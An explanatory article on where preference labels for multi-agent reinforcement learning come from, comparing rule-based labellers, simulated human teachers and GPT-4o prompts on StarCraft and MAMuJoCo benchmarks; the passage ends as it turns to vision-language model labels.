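# Rules and Language Models as Sources of Preference Labels for Multi-Agent Trajectories

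## Preference labels for teams of agents

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents, usually programs that control game characters or robots, learn to act together in one environment. Each agent has a policy, which maps its observations to actions. In the standard set-up, the environment gives a numerical reward after every step, and training adjusts the policies to raise the return, the sum of the rewards over an episode. Someone has to write the reward function first, which is hard to do well for a team. For example, agents that earn points for damaging their opponents may get very good at causing damage and still lose.

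Preference labels are a way around this. A labeller compares two recorded episodes and marks one as better or both as equal, and the policies learn from a thousand or more of these labels. In principle the labeller is a person, but for teams of agents it is nearly always a hand-written rule or a large language model (LLM). This raises the questions of how often these substitutes are right, and what "right" means when no person has looked at the episodes.

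### From labels to a policy

A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in an episode or a segment of one. In a joint trajectory, each step includes the actions of all the agents. *O-MAPL* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2025) represents it as (s1, a1), …, (sK, aK), where each s describes the whole environment and each a contains one action per agent. If five units fight for 36 steps, their joint trajectory therefore contains 36 states and 180 individual actions. No agent sees the full state, so in practice the training code joins the agents' partial observations and uses those instead.

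To learn from a label, a training method needs some link between the label and a reward. The usual link is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. If R(A) and R(B) are the total rewards of trajectories A and B, the probability that a labeller prefers A is

P(A over B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

If trajectory A has a total reward of 12 and trajectory B has 10, the difference is 2, and the probability of preferring A is 1 / (1 + exp(−2)), or about 0.88. A labeller who fits the model therefore picks A about 88 times in 100 and B the other 12 times. Only the difference matters, so totals of 102 and 100 give the same probability. Equal totals give 0.5, and a gap of 5 gives more than 0.99.

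*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) explains that the formula follows if the labeller perceives each option's reward plus a random error drawn from a Gumbel distribution, so that mistakes are common when two options are close and rare when they are far apart. A script that always prefers the higher return makes no such mistakes, whether the gap is 2 or 0.01. When a method fits the formula to such labels, the fit can keep improving as the learned rewards move further and further apart. The objective in O-MAPL includes an extra term that keeps the rewards from growing without limit.

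There are two ways to get from the formula to a policy. The first is to train a reward model, a function (usually a neural network) that assigns a reward to every step. Training adjusts the function so that its totals make the observed labels probable. If the model gives A and B totals of 12 and 10 and the label favours A, the penalty is −ln 0.88, or about 0.13. If the label favours B, the penalty is about 2.13, and training moves the totals towards the opposite order. An ordinary multi-agent algorithm then trains the policies on this model's rewards as if they came from the environment.

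Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built a pipeline of this kind, but the rewards it learned were sparse and spiky. The labels concern only the total reward over a trajectory, so the model can put all the reward on the last step, which teaches a policy little. They added a penalty for large jumps in reward between neighbouring steps, which spreads the reward more evenly.

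O-MAPL learns policies from preference labels without first training a reward model. Bui and colleagues argue that a separate reward model needs many labels to cover the possible states and actions, and that the policy suffers when reward learning and policy learning do not match. O-MAPL uses a Q-function, Q(s, a), which estimates the return the team can expect after joint action a in state s, and V(s), the value of the state itself. The reward of a step then equals Q(s, a) − γV(s′), where s′ is the next state (averaged over the possible ones) and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. O-MAPL puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula in place of the reward and fits Q to the labels directly. The policies then imitate the recorded actions, with more weight on actions whose Q is high relative to V. The team's Q is a weighted sum of one Q per agent, which lets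 each agent act on its own observations after training.

Both routes use the same formula and the same labels, so a wrong label enters the fit either way.

### SMAC and MAMuJoCo

Much of the evidence on these labels comes from two benchmarks. SMAC, the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, consists of small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. Each agent commands one unit, and the team must destroy enemy units that follow built-in heuristics. Task names usually give the two sides, so 5m_vs_6m sets five Marines against six. Bui and colleagues use four tasks from this first version, of which 5m_vs_6m and 2c_vs_64zg count as hard, and 6h_vs_8z and corridor as super hard. The second version, SMACv2, randomises the starting positions and unit types and changes how far units can see and shoot, so teams face more varied situations. Its task names give the faction (protoss, terran or zerg) and the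 team sizes, from 5 against 5 up to 20 against 23. Researchers report the return and the win rate, which is the share of test battles the team wins.

MAMuJoCo divides the body of a simulated robot among several agents, which have to move it together. The relevant tasks are Hopper, Ant and HalfCheetah. At each step, an agent's action is one continuous number in Hopper and HalfCheetah and four in Ant. There is no opponent and no win or loss, so the return is the only score.

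These figures for some of the tasks come from the data that Bui and colleagues assembled:

| Task | Benchmark | Numbers in one state | Longest episode, in steps | Average return in the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5m_vs_6m | SMACv1 | 780 | 36 | 13.3 |
| corridor | SMACv1 | 2,610 | 394 | 12.7 |
| protoss_5_vs_5 | SMACv2 | 130 | 142 | 16.1 |
| protoss_20_vs_23 | SMACv2 | 901 | 200 | 14.4 |
| Hopper | MAMuJoCo | 42 | 1,000 | 1,354 |
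| HalfCheetah | MAMuJoCo | 138 | 1,000 | 1,641 |

Returns of 12 and 10 would be typical for a pair of episodes in 5m_vs_6m. In HalfCheetah, two episodes' returns can easily differ by several hundred, which would make the Bradley–Terry probability effectively 1. The formula is only informative if the rewards are on a suitable scale, and a reward model has to learn that scale.

The trajectories in these experiments are recordings of policies trained to different levels, and a recording's quality tier is the level of the policy that produced it. The tiers are poor, medium and good for SMACv1; poor, medium and expert for SMACv2; and medium-replay, medium and expert for MAMuJoCo. The recordings come from earlier work, except for the poor and expert SMACv2 recordings, which Bui and colleagues generated because the earlier data covered only the medium tier. They drew 2,000 pairs for each SMAC task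 and 1,000 for each MAMuJoCo task.

### Why a team is harder to label

Multi-agent trajectories are hard to label partly because of their size. The longest episodes in corridor hold about a million numbers (394 states of 2,610 numbers each). A script can add up rewards over any length, but a person or a language model needs a summary or a video, and then has to follow many units that act at once. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference*, Mu, Luan and colleagues (2026) expect this to overload evaluators and cause mistakes, for example in battle-arena games, where an evaluator has to weigh attackers, defenders and supporters together. This is plausible, but their experiments use scripts as teachers, so they don't test it on people.

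A team label also doesn't show which agent did what, because it judges the whole joint trajectory. A 36-step battle with five Marines gets one label for 180 actions. If four Marines win the battle while the fifth stands in a corner, the label favours the trajectory, and the idle Marine gets the same credit as the rest. In *Offline Multi-Agent Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Kou, Li and colleagues (2025) treat this as a mismatch between preference and behaviour, and their method for SMAC learns from the rejected segments as well as the preferred ones. The general problem is called credit assignment, where an agent cannot easily separate its own contribution to a shared reward from what its teammates did at the same time. Enough pairs can help, since the idle Marine will appear in defeats too, but the training method then has to infer each agent's contribution, which the labels do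 not contain.

A per-agent label is a judgement of one agent's contribution. Mu and colleagues give every agent its own teacher, which compares that agent's behaviour in two segments. One of their test games has a speaker that knows the target but cannot move and a listener that can move but does not know the target. The speaker's teacher checks whether the message matches the target, and the listener's teacher checks how precisely the listener reaches the landmark. In three small games of this type, the resulting policies came close to those trained on the true reward.

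Their theory, however, makes the strong assumption that an agent's teacher approves a change in that agent's policy exactly when the change raises the expected return of the whole team. Given this and some further assumptions, they prove that training on the labels leads to a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can raise the team's return by changing only its own policy. The equilibrium can still be a poor result for the team if a better plan requires two agents to change together.

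*MARS-RA* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead compares agents with each other. At each step, a model that can read images compares the camera views of two robots and decides which robot contributed more. The Bradley–Terry formula then converts these judgments into a score for each robot. Mu and colleagues object to comparisons between agents because they assume the agents have similar roles. This objection seems right for a speaker and a listener, but much weaker for robots of the same type herding sheep together.

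Some papers attach a list of labels to each pair, one per agent, but the labels have a different meaning. In the work of Zhang and colleagues, and in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026), each label records which joint trajectory that agent would prefer given its own reward. This makes sense in games where the agents' interests differ. When all agents share one reward, the labels differ only by noise, so they don't help identify the idle Marine.

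### The missing human labels

Bui and colleagues reported in 2025 that no human-labelled preference datasets existed for multi-agent reinforcement learning, so they generated labels with a rule and with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. None has turned up since in preprints on the subject, although a dataset from a neighbouring field such as traffic simulation could have been missed. Mu and colleagues were still using scripts to label preferences in August 2026.

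Human preference labels are more available for single agents than for teams. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) uses sets in which domain experts compared 100-step clips of simulated robots against stated criteria. Those sets have only 100 or 500 pairs each, while the 19 SMAC tasks in O-MAPL needed 38,000 pairs in total, which would take a person more than 600 hours at one minute per pair. Labeling time alone probably explains a good part of the gap.

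People also give feedback on teams in other forms. In *M3HF* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), people watched videos of agents playing Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, and wrote advice such as "I think the red chef needs to be responsible for getting the onion". A language model turned the advice into new reward terms, in this case a reward for staying near the onion. The agents received such advice at most five times in a training run. This is human judgement of a team, but it doesn't compare pairs of trajectories, so it can't be used to check preference labels.

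### What counts as a correct label

Researchers use four standards to judge whether a preference label is correct. The simplest is the environment's return, which counts a label as correct if it favours the trajectory with the higher total reward. In a simulator, this return is exact and takes no extra work to obtain. However, this standard relies on the reward function that the labels were supposed to replace, including any flaws it has, and a script that ranks trajectories by return scores 100% by construction.

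The final outcome, such as victory in a battle, is closer to what the designers want, but it is coarse because any two defeats count as equal. MAMuJoCo also has no such outcome. Preference learning was originally meant to capture human judgement, but that is expensive to collect and people do not always agree.

The fourth standard is the performance of the policy that learns from the labels, which Bui and colleagues use to compare their two label sources. This standard measures how well the labels serve their purpose. But it applies to the labels as a set and also depends on the training algorithm and the recorded data, so a good score does not mean that any particular label was right.

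These standards can give different labels to the same pair. *GARDEN* (2026), a paper on automated reward design, gives the reward in SMAX, a reimplementation of SMAC, as 1 point if the team eliminates all enemies and at least one ally survives, plus a reward for reducing the enemies' health. Suppose a team loses two battles against six equal enemies. In battle A it spreads its fire and leaves all six alive with a tenth of their health. In battle B it kills four and never touches the other two. If the reward for reducing health is proportional to damage, A has the higher return, because the team removed 90% of the enemies' health in A and 67% in B. The two battles are equal by outcome. Someone who knows the game may well choose B, because dead units stop shooting. Only a training run can show which label produces the team that wins more battles.

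*NiceWebRL* (2025), which introduces a software library for experiments with people, describes a study in which people played Overcooked with two different trained agents, E3T and CEC. E3T succeeded in more episodes, but people rated it lower. The original study, *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025), collected the ratings with seven survey questions after each episode. These ratings are opinions about a partner, not labels on pairs of trajectories, but a labeller who judged by success would have ranked the two agents in the opposite order from one who judged by people's opinions.

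## How a rule produces a label

The rules that replace a human labeller are only a few lines of code each, and they differ mainly in the information they need. Some add up the rewards in a recording, while others need only the identity of the policy that produced it. The information a rule needs determines which pairs it can label, what mistakes it makes, and whether it would work on a task without a reward function, where preference labels should help most.

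### Labels from quality tiers

For O-MAPL, Bui and colleagues used a rule from Inverse Preference Learning, a single-agent method by Hejna and Sadigh. A script applies the rule by drawing two trajectories from recordings of known quality, looking up the tier of each, and marking the one from the higher tier as better. If one StarCraft battle comes from the "good" recordings and the other from the "poor" ones, the script labels the first as better. The script doesn't process the battles, so labelling a 394-step episode takes no more work than labelling a 36-step one.

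The rule produces no label when both trajectories come from the same tier. If there are three tiers of equal size and the script pairs trajectories at random, two paired trajectories have a one in three chance of coming from the same tier, so about 667 of 2,000 pairs would have no label. In general, the share of same-tier pairs is the sum of the squares of each tier's share of the trajectories, which here is 3 × (1/3)² = 1/3.

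The tier rule can't label two trajectories from the same tier, and such pairs are more common when the tiers are unequal in size. *MisoDICE* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2025), a method that learns by imitation from recordings of unknown quality, uses a mixture of 200 expert and 1,000 poor trajectories for each task. About 72% of random pairs from this mixture come from the same tier ((1/6)² + (5/6)²), so the rule could label only about 556 of 2,000 pairs, even if the script had the correct tier for every trajectory.

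A researcher can discard pairs of trajectories from the same tier, label them as ties, or draw only pairs from different tiers. Labeling them as ties would be a mistake, because a medium policy can win one battle and lose the next. O-MAPL uses binary labels, which don't allow ties, so Bui and colleagues presumably paired trajectories from different tiers.

Cross-tier labels can also be wrong, since a tier describes a policy and not an episode. Suppose a good policy wins 80% of its battles and a medium policy wins 50%. If the script pairs one battle from each:

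- in 40% of pairs the good policy wins and the medium one loses, so the label matches the outcome;
- in 10% the medium policy wins and the good one loses, so the label contradicts the outcome;
- in the other 50% both win or both lose, and the outcome can't confirm or refute the label.

Among pairs with exactly one winner, the label is then wrong one time in five. The error rate rises as the tiers get closer. The MAMuJoCo data probably has this problem, because "medium-replay" recordings usually contain episodes from the whole training run of a medium policy, and the late episodes can be about as good as the "medium" recordings.

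A reward model may also learn to recognise which policy produced a trajectory instead of recognising good play. If the poor policies opened every battle by walking left, the model could fit the labels by penalising any team that walks left. Comparisons within a tier could correct this, since some teams that walk left win and others lose, but the rule cannot label those pairs.

The tiers usually come from the reward. Kou and colleagues trained teams on SMAC with two standard algorithms, saved the policies at fixed intervals, and sorted them into poor, medium and good pools by episode return. The tier rule doesn't use the reward when it labels a pair, but in a case like this it depends on tiers that were built from the reward.

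### Labels from returns

MisoDICE, by Bui and colleagues, also uses a return rule. The script adds up the rewards in each of two trajectories and marks the one with the higher total as better. The rule requires the returns, or accurate estimates of them, but it can label any pair whose returns differ, including two trajectories from the same tier.

MisoDICE trains O-MAPL on the labels, uses the resulting Q and V to estimate a reward for every step, and sums these estimates for each of the 1,200 trajectories. It then treats the top-ranked trajectories as expert play and imitates them. Anyone who already has the returns could rank the trajectories directly, without labels. The return rule is therefore useful here mainly as a comparison for other labels, and as a substitute for language-model labels on MAMuJoCo, where Bui and colleagues found that language models could not give meaningful preferences.

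Learning a reward from labels that were computed from rewards makes more sense when the reward is sparse, meaning that the environment gives it only rarely. *Preference-Guided Learning for Sparse-Reward Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) labels pairs of episodes by comparing their total rewards, then learns a denser reward from the labels, with one signal for the team and one for each agent. Every episode has a total reward, but the total doesn't show which steps earned it, so the learned reward adds information.

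If the labels come from a reward, a reward model that fits them should resemble that reward. Zhu, Qiu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Decoding Global Preferences* with MAPT, a multi-agent preference transformer. MAPT uses the type of neural network behind language models to model how the team's preference depends on different time steps and on cooperation between agents. They report that the reward MAPT learned closely resembles reward functions written by experts.

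Kou and colleagues got a worse result with the same model. Its predictions failed to reconstruct the true reward on MMM2, one of the super hard SMAC maps. Their preference datasets contain only 500 labelled pairs each, which may be part of the reason. The disagreement also shows that a model may not recover the true reward even from labels computed with it.

### High returns and bad teamwork

In MisoDICE, Bui and colleagues object to the return rule because agents may pursue their own rewards at the team's expense. In SMAC, for example, agents might keep attacking to raise their individual scores while neglecting their health, weapon cooldowns and positions, and the team would lose the battle. A trajectory with a higher return would then show worse cooperation.

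The objection's point about individual scores doesn't fit SMAC, which gives the whole team one shared reward. MisoDICE's formal model also has a single reward function for all agents. A Marine that focuses on dealing damage therefore raises its teammates' returns as much as its own. The objection could still apply to the team if a team could earn a high return from damage and still lose.

Whether that can happen depends on how SMAC builds its reward. By default, the team earns points for the damage it deals to enemy health and shields, 10 points for each enemy it kills, and 200 for winning. SMAC then scales the points so that the maximum is 20. Leaving aside enemies that recover health, the return of a whole battle is

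R = 20 × (D + 10K + 200W) / (H + 10N + 200)

where D is the damage dealt, K is the number of enemies killed, and W is 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. H is the enemies' total health and shields at the start, and N is their number. Damage to the team's own units doesn't enter the formula.

A Marine has 45 health points, so in 5m_vs_6m the denominator is 270 + 60 + 200 = 530. A victory requires killing all six enemies, so it always earns 20. In the narrowest possible defeat, the team kills five Marines and leaves the sixth almost dead, which earns just under 20 × (270 + 50) / 530, or about 12.1. The return rule therefore can't rank a defeat above a victory in this task.

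The same holds on the other maps, because only a winning team collects all the points. But the gap shrinks as the enemy army grows. In 2c_vs_64zg the team faces 64 Zerglings with 35 health points each, and it earns about 18.6 in the narrowest defeat.

A team could still, in principle, collect more than 20 points without winning, because Protoss shields recharge when a unit is out of combat and damage to them counts again. The team would have to deal a lot of extra damage to make up for the 200 points it misses by not winning. Average returns in the O-MAPL data range from 10.7 to 16.2 across the SMAC tasks, as one would expect from a mixture of victories and defeats under this formula.

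The return rule is weaker at ranking two defeats. Of the two defeats compared earlier, one ended with all six enemies at a tenth of their health, and the other with four dead and two untouched. If the enemies are Marines, the first earns 243 points, a return of 9.2. The second earns 180 points for damage and 40 for kills, a total of 220 and a return of 8.3, so the rule ranks the first higher even with the points for kills included. Two victories over Marines both earn a return of 20, so the rule cannot distinguish a win with all five units alive from a win with only one.

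The objection is stronger for the segments that Kou and colleagues compare, because a segment from the middle of a battle doesn't include the 200 points for winning. Suppose one team pulls its wounded units back for ten steps to let their shields recharge, while another stands still and trades fire, losing units. The first team earns nothing in those steps and the second earns points for damage, so the rule labels the exchange of fire as better, even if the retreat later wins the battle. This problem is much smaller for MisoDICE, which labels whole trajectories.

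### One label per agent

Kou and colleagues' script labels the team and each agent. It takes the team label from the true reward. For each agent's label, it uses a version of the tier rule. It looks up the level of the policy that controlled the agent in each segment and favours the segment with the higher level.

This requires recordings in which agents on the same team play at different levels, and Kou and colleagues made these themselves. On 2s3z, a map with two Stalkers and three Zealots on each side, they gave one to three randomly chosen agents a medium policy and the rest a poor one. Their example pair is:

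| Agent | Policy in segment 0 | Policy in segment 1 | Per-agent label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalker 1 | medium | poor | segment 0 |
| Stalker 2 | poor | medium | segment 1 |
| Zealot 1 | medium | poor | segment 0 |
| Zealot 2 | medium | poor | segment 0 |
| Zealot 3 | poor | medium | segment 1 |

The team label favours segment 0, but two of the five agents had the better policy in segment 1. A method that uses only the team label would push those two agents away from their better behaviour. Kou and colleagues built data of this kind for twelve maps, with a low-quality and a medium-quality set for each. The medium-quality sets mix good and poor policies.

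Most pairs probably have ties among their per-agent labels. If one, two and three medium agents are equally common, each agent has a 40% chance of a medium policy in any one battle. The two policies that controlled an agent across a pair then have the same level 52% of the time (0.4² + 0.6²). When they do, the script has no basis for a preference.

The levels are also a rough guide to what an agent did. Kou and colleagues sorted their policies by the return of the whole team, so an agent inherits the level of the team it trained with. If four Marines learned to win while the fifth learned to stand in a corner, the fifth Marine's policy would still go into the good pool, and its per-agent label would favour standing in a corner. Agents from different training runs may also coordinate badly, so a medium agent could play worse than its level suggests. The per-agent labels are correct by construction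 about the policy's level, but not necessarily about the agent's contribution.

### Simulated human teachers

Scripts that always favour the higher return are more consistent than people, so *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) defines scripted teachers that make human-like mistakes on purpose. Its four tasks each involve a single agent, either a simulated robot that walks or a robot arm that presses a button or sweeps an object. But the teachers' definitions use only rewards, so they work equally well with a team's shared reward.

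The ideal teacher compares the totals of two segments of H steps. If r_t(A) is the reward of segment A at step t, then

label = A if Σ r_t(A) > Σ r_t(B), and B otherwise.

The "otherwise" case includes exact ties, so the formula labels the second segment as preferred when the totals are equal. This would matter in a task like 5m_vs_6m, where all victories earn the same return.

The noisy teacher follows the Bradley–Terry model with two extra parameters, β and γ:

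P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β (G(A) − G(B)))), where G(A) = Σ γ^(H−t) r_t(A)

The parameter β sets how closely the teacher follows the rewards. With γ = 1 and totals of 12 and 10, the teacher picks the higher total with probability 0.5 if β is 0, 0.73 if β is 0.5, and 0.88 if β is 1. As β grows without limit, the noisy teacher approaches the ideal one.

The same β produces different amounts of noise in different tasks. With β = 1, a teacher in 5m_vs_6m would pick the narrowest defeat over a victory less than once in 2,000 pairs, because their returns differ by about 8. In 2c_vs_64zg, where the returns differ by about 1.4, it would make this mistake about one time in five. A researcher who copies β = 1 from B-Pref to a multi-agent task therefore has to check the scale of the rewards first.

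The parameter γ, which is at most 1, makes the teacher short-sighted. A reward k steps before the end of the segment is multiplied by γ^k, so with γ = 0.9, a reward 20 steps before the end counts for 12% of its value. Suppose segment A earns 4 points 20 steps before the end and segment B earns 1 point on the last step. The ideal teacher favours A, but the short-sighted teacher favours B because it values A at 0.49 and B at 1. Lee and colleagues included γ because a person may mostly remember the end of a clip.

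The erring teacher flips its label with probability ε, regardless of how much the segments' returns differ. With ε = 0.1, about 200 of 2,000 labels would contradict the return, including some for pairs where one segment is far better. The noisy teacher makes most of its mistakes on pairs with similar returns.

Two other teachers do not always choose between the segments. The skipping teacher discards the pair if neither total reaches a threshold δ_skip, as a person might when neither segment shows the desired behaviour. The "equal" teacher marks the pair as a tie if the totals differ by less than δ_equal. For a tie, the training penalty is the average of the penalties for the two possible labels, which pushes the reward model to give both segments the same total.

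The full script combines all of these in a fixed order:

1. It discards the pair if both totals are below δ_skip.
2. If the totals differ by less than δ_equal, it returns a tie.
3. Otherwise, it draws a preference from the formula with β and γ.
4. It flips this preference with probability ε.

Lee and colleagues changed one setting at a time so that they could measure each effect separately:

| Teacher | Setting | Label when the totals are 12 and 10 |
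|---|---|---|
| Ideal | β → ∞, γ = 1, ε = 0, both thresholds 0 | Always the 12 |
| Noisy | β = 1 | The 12 in 88% of cases |
| Short-sighted | γ = 0.9 | Depends on when the rewards came |
| Erring | ε = 0.1 | The 12 in 90% of cases |
| Skipping | δ_skip above 0 | No label if δ_skip is above 12, otherwise the 12 |
| Equal | δ_equal above 0 | A tie if δ_equal is above 2, otherwise the 12 |

Lee and colleagues concede that none of these teachers may exactly model a person on its own. Any combination of them is also limited, because every teacher starts from the true reward and distorts it, so none can account for anything the reward leaves out. A person watching a SMAC battle might mark a team down because one Marine stood in a corner or because most of its units died, but a simulated teacher would do this only by accident.

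### What the rules need to know in advance

The tier rule needs a record of which policies produced the recordings and how good those policies are. The return rule needs the total reward of every trajectory. Kou and colleagues' script needs the rewards and the level of the policy behind each agent. B-Pref's teachers need the reward at every step if they are short-sighted, and someone has to choose their thresholds in units of that reward.

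Lee and colleagues label data with a scripted teacher that uses the true reward, because a person's reward function can't be observed and a person would be too slow to label for every algorithm under test. They score each algorithm by dividing the average return of the policies trained on preferences by that of policies trained directly on the reward. A score near 1 means that training on preferences instead of the reward lowered the return only slightly.

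A score near 1 does not show that preferences would work on a task without a reward, because the labels carry information that such a task lacks. The labels are also unusually easy to learn from because, exact ties aside, those from the ideal teacher never form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and some sum of step rewards always explains them. A person may care about something that no such sum can express, such as whether the team stuck to its plan. The erring and noisy teachers make the labels less consistent, but their mistakes are random and can average out over enough labels. But if a person consistently overrates aggressive play, more labels from that person will only reinforce the bias.

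The tier rule is the easiest of these to use without a reward, provided the tiers are defined by something else. Kou and colleagues mention robot teams whose human operators have different levels of skill. A researcher could sort recordings from such teams into tiers by the operators' experience. A script could then label pairs, though it would mark even an expert's worst run as better than a novice's best.

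## How a language model produces a label

A language model can label a recorded battle only after someone has turned the battle into text. Bui and colleagues wrote a template for doing this. They took the procedure from DPM, an earlier method that also prompts a language model about individual agents. The appendix to the O-MAPL paper shows the template filled in for two battles on 5m_vs_6m, the StarCraft map on which five Marines fight six. A reader can use this example to follow one label from the game to the stored answer.

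### From a battle to 16 numbers

A script first reads the last state of each battle. It records every unit's remaining health as a fraction of full health, counts the dead on each side, adds up each side's remaining health, and notes how many steps the battle took.

In the printed example, trajectory 1 lasts 28 steps. Its recording contains 780 numbers per state, or 21,840 in total, plus 140 actions by the five Marines. The prompt describes it with 16 numbers: 11 health values, two death counts, two health totals and the length. Only 12 of these are independent, because the counts and totals can be calculated from the health values.

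The script then puts the numbers for both battles into the template, which has these parts:

1. GPT-4o's role, which is to be a "helpful and honest judge of good game playing" and to assess how much the agents' actions contributed to victory.
2. The map and the two teams, with a note that Marines are ranged units.
3. The objective, which is to defeat all enemies while keeping as many allies as possible alive.
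4. The preference. GPT-4o should favour the battle that preserves the allies' health and greatly reduces the enemies' health. If the battles are similar, it should favour the shorter one.
5. The numbers for trajectory 1 and trajectory 2.
6. The permitted answers: #1 if trajectory 1 seems better, #2 if trajectory 2 does, and #0 if the choice is difficult or the two seem similar.
7. A reminder that fewer allied losses and more damage to the enemy are generally better, and an instruction to leave out explanations.

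If GPT-4o returns #1, the pair goes into the dataset with trajectory 1 marked as preferred. This label has the same form as one from the tier rule, and the training code handles both the same way.

### The printed example

These are the numbers for the two battles:

| | Trajectory 1 | Trajectory 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Health of the five allies | 0.067 for two, 0 for three | 0 for all five |
| Health of the six enemies | 0.040 for one, 0 for five | 0.120 and 0.200 for two, 0 for four |
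| Allied deaths | 3 | 5 |
| Enemy deaths | 5 | 4 |
| Total allied health | 0.133 | 0.000 |
| Total enemy health | 0.040 | 0.320 |
| Steps | 28 | 23 |

(The appendix drops one of the dead enemies' zeros in trajectory 1. Bui and colleagues print all six values in their conference slides.)

Trajectory 1 is better by every measure of health and deaths. Trajectory 2 is only shorter, and length matters only between similar battles. Anyone who follows the instructions has to answer #1, and so does a script with a single line of arithmetic:

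score = total allied health − total enemy health

Trajectory 1 scores 0.133 − 0.040 = 0.093 and trajectory 2 scores 0 − 0.320 = −0.320, so the script picks trajectory 1.

The return rule also prefers trajectory 1, which has earned about 12.0 points by its last state under SMAC's reward formula, compared with about 11.2 for trajectory 2. This pair is therefore too easy to show whether GPT-4o adds anything to a rule.

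### A rule written in English

The one-line script works because Bui and colleagues had already decided which battle counts as better. They state the criterion in the objective, the preference and the closing reminder, and GPT-4o only has to apply it. In this respect the prompt is a rule like those in the previous section, but written in English instead of code.

The script also covers more than this example. When a battle is fought to the end, one side has no health left, so a victory scores above zero and a defeat scores below zero. The script therefore ranks every victory above every defeat. It ranks victories by the team's remaining health and defeats by the enemy's, as the instructions require. A difficult trade-off between the two totals can arise only if a battle stops early, for example because time runs out.

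This rule separates some battles that the return rule can't, such as two victories over Marines, where the prompt favours the one with more allied health left. That is arguably an improvement, but it comes from the instructions, not from GPT-4o's knowledge of StarCraft.

GPT-4o's own judgement matters more when health and deaths favour different trajectories. In one of the two defeats described earlier, all six enemies were left at a tenth of their health. In the other, four were dead and two were untouched. The script scores these −0.6 and −2.0 and picks the first. GPT-4o also gets the death counts, 0 and 4, and might favour the second. The prompt sets no threshold for "similar", which leaves GPT-4o some room to decide. Comparing GPT-4o's labels with the script's on every pair would take minutes and show how much of the judgement is the model's own.

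### What the text leaves out

The text that GPT-4o reads doesn't include the result of either battle. In trajectory 2 all five allies are dead, so the team lost. Trajectory 1 has survivors on both sides after 28 steps, so the battle wasn't over in the state that the script read. The last enemy has 0.040 of its 45 health points, or 1.8, and one shot from a Marine removes 6. The two surviving allies have 3 points each, so the enemy would need two shots to kill them both, while they need only one to kill it. The team very probably won, which would raise its return from 12.0 to 20. GPT-4o has to work this out from the decimals, although a line with the result would have added only a few tokens (the word fragments in which a language model reads and writes).

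The text also leaves out the agents' actions, even though Bui and colleagues ask GPT-4o to assess them. This affects the idle Marine from earlier. Suppose it stands untouched in a corner while the other four Marines win the battle, and only one of the four survives, with 0.1 of its health. The team's total health is then 1.1. In another battle all five Marines fight, and two survive with 0.3 each, for a total of 0.6. Both teams won with two survivors, so the instructions favour the one with more health left, which is the team with the idle Marine. Under the return rule, the two battles would be equal.

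Shields, positions and weapon cooldowns also seem to be missing. Bui and colleagues list all three, along with unit types and the meanings of actions, among the information that they put into the prompts. The printed prompt contains none of them except the type of unit on each side. Marines have no shields, so a prompt for another map might contain more, but the token counts suggest otherwise:

| Task | Units on both sides | Prompt tokens per pair | Cost of 2,000 pairs |
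|---|---|---|---|
| 5m_vs_6m | 11 | 693 | $1.74 |
| protoss_5_vs_5 | 10 | 730 | $1.83 |
| protoss_10_vs_10 | 20 | 830 | $2.08 |
| protoss_20_vs_20 | 40 | 1,030 | $2.58 |
| 2c_vs_64zg | 66 | 1,249 | $3.13 |

In the Protoss tasks, each extra unit adds 10 tokens, five for each of the two trajectories. A health value such as 0.067 takes about five tokens with its comma and space, which leaves no room for a separate shield value, position or unit type.

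Missing shields would matter most for Protoss teams. A Stalker has as many shield points as health points, so one that has lost its whole shield would look unhurt unless the script had already added shields to the health value. Missing unit types would matter for the Zerg teams of SMACv2, which can include Banelings, units that attack by blowing themselves up. A team that uses its Banelings well loses them on purpose, but those deaths count as losses in the prompt. GPT-4o may well have learned how Banelings work, but it can't apply that if it can't tell which of the dead units were Banelings.

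Newer models are much better at reasoning than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, but with this template they would receive the same 16 numbers per battle.

### A tenth of a cent per label

Bui and colleagues paid $42.53 for GPT-4o's labels on all 38,000 SMAC pairs, or about 0.11 cents per pair, using OpenAI's discounted batch service. At this price, a million labels would cost about $1,100, though they warn that the method becomes costly for larger datasets.

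Nearly all of the money went on the prompts, which totalled 33.9 million tokens, or about 890 per pair. GPT-4o's answers totalled 112,756 tokens, or about three per pair, which is enough for "#1" but not for written reasoning. A 200-token explanation for each pair would have roughly doubled the price, because output tokens cost more than input tokens. The totals fit one query per pair, so Bui and colleagues evidently did not ask about each pair in both orders. Doing so would have shown whether GPT-4o favours whichever trajectory comes first.

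An immediate answer is probably good enough for comparing two totals, but the one-line script can do that too, and it is free. An immediate answer works less well in a close case, such as one where health and deaths favor different trajectories, because the model has to weigh everything before it writes its first word.

### Unreadable states in MAMuJoCo

Bui and colleagues made no LLM labels for MAMuJoCo because, they say, its states contain nothing like health points or deaths that a language model could interpret. In Hopper, for example, a state consists mostly of joint angles and velocities.

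This explanation is only partly convincing, because a script could translate the numbers into words. A bigger obstacle is that the last state of a run doesn't summarise the run. The last state of a battle shows who is alive and how badly hurt they are, but the last state of a run shows a robot in mid-stride, whether it ran fast or slowly for the previous 999 steps. Bui and colleagues describe the reliance on a meaningful final state as a limitation of the whole approach, especially for long episodes.

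A researcher could instead summarise each run, for instance by its average forward speed. But forward speed is most of the reward in HalfCheetah, so the model would be picking the larger of two numbers that nearly amount to the return, which the return rule already does.

### Labels from images

A vision-language model accepts images as well as text, so it doesn't need a readable state. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback Without Reward Modeling* (Luu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a single robot arm in four simulated tasks: opening a drawer, opening a safe door, sliding a plate to a goal and sweeping a puck into a hole.

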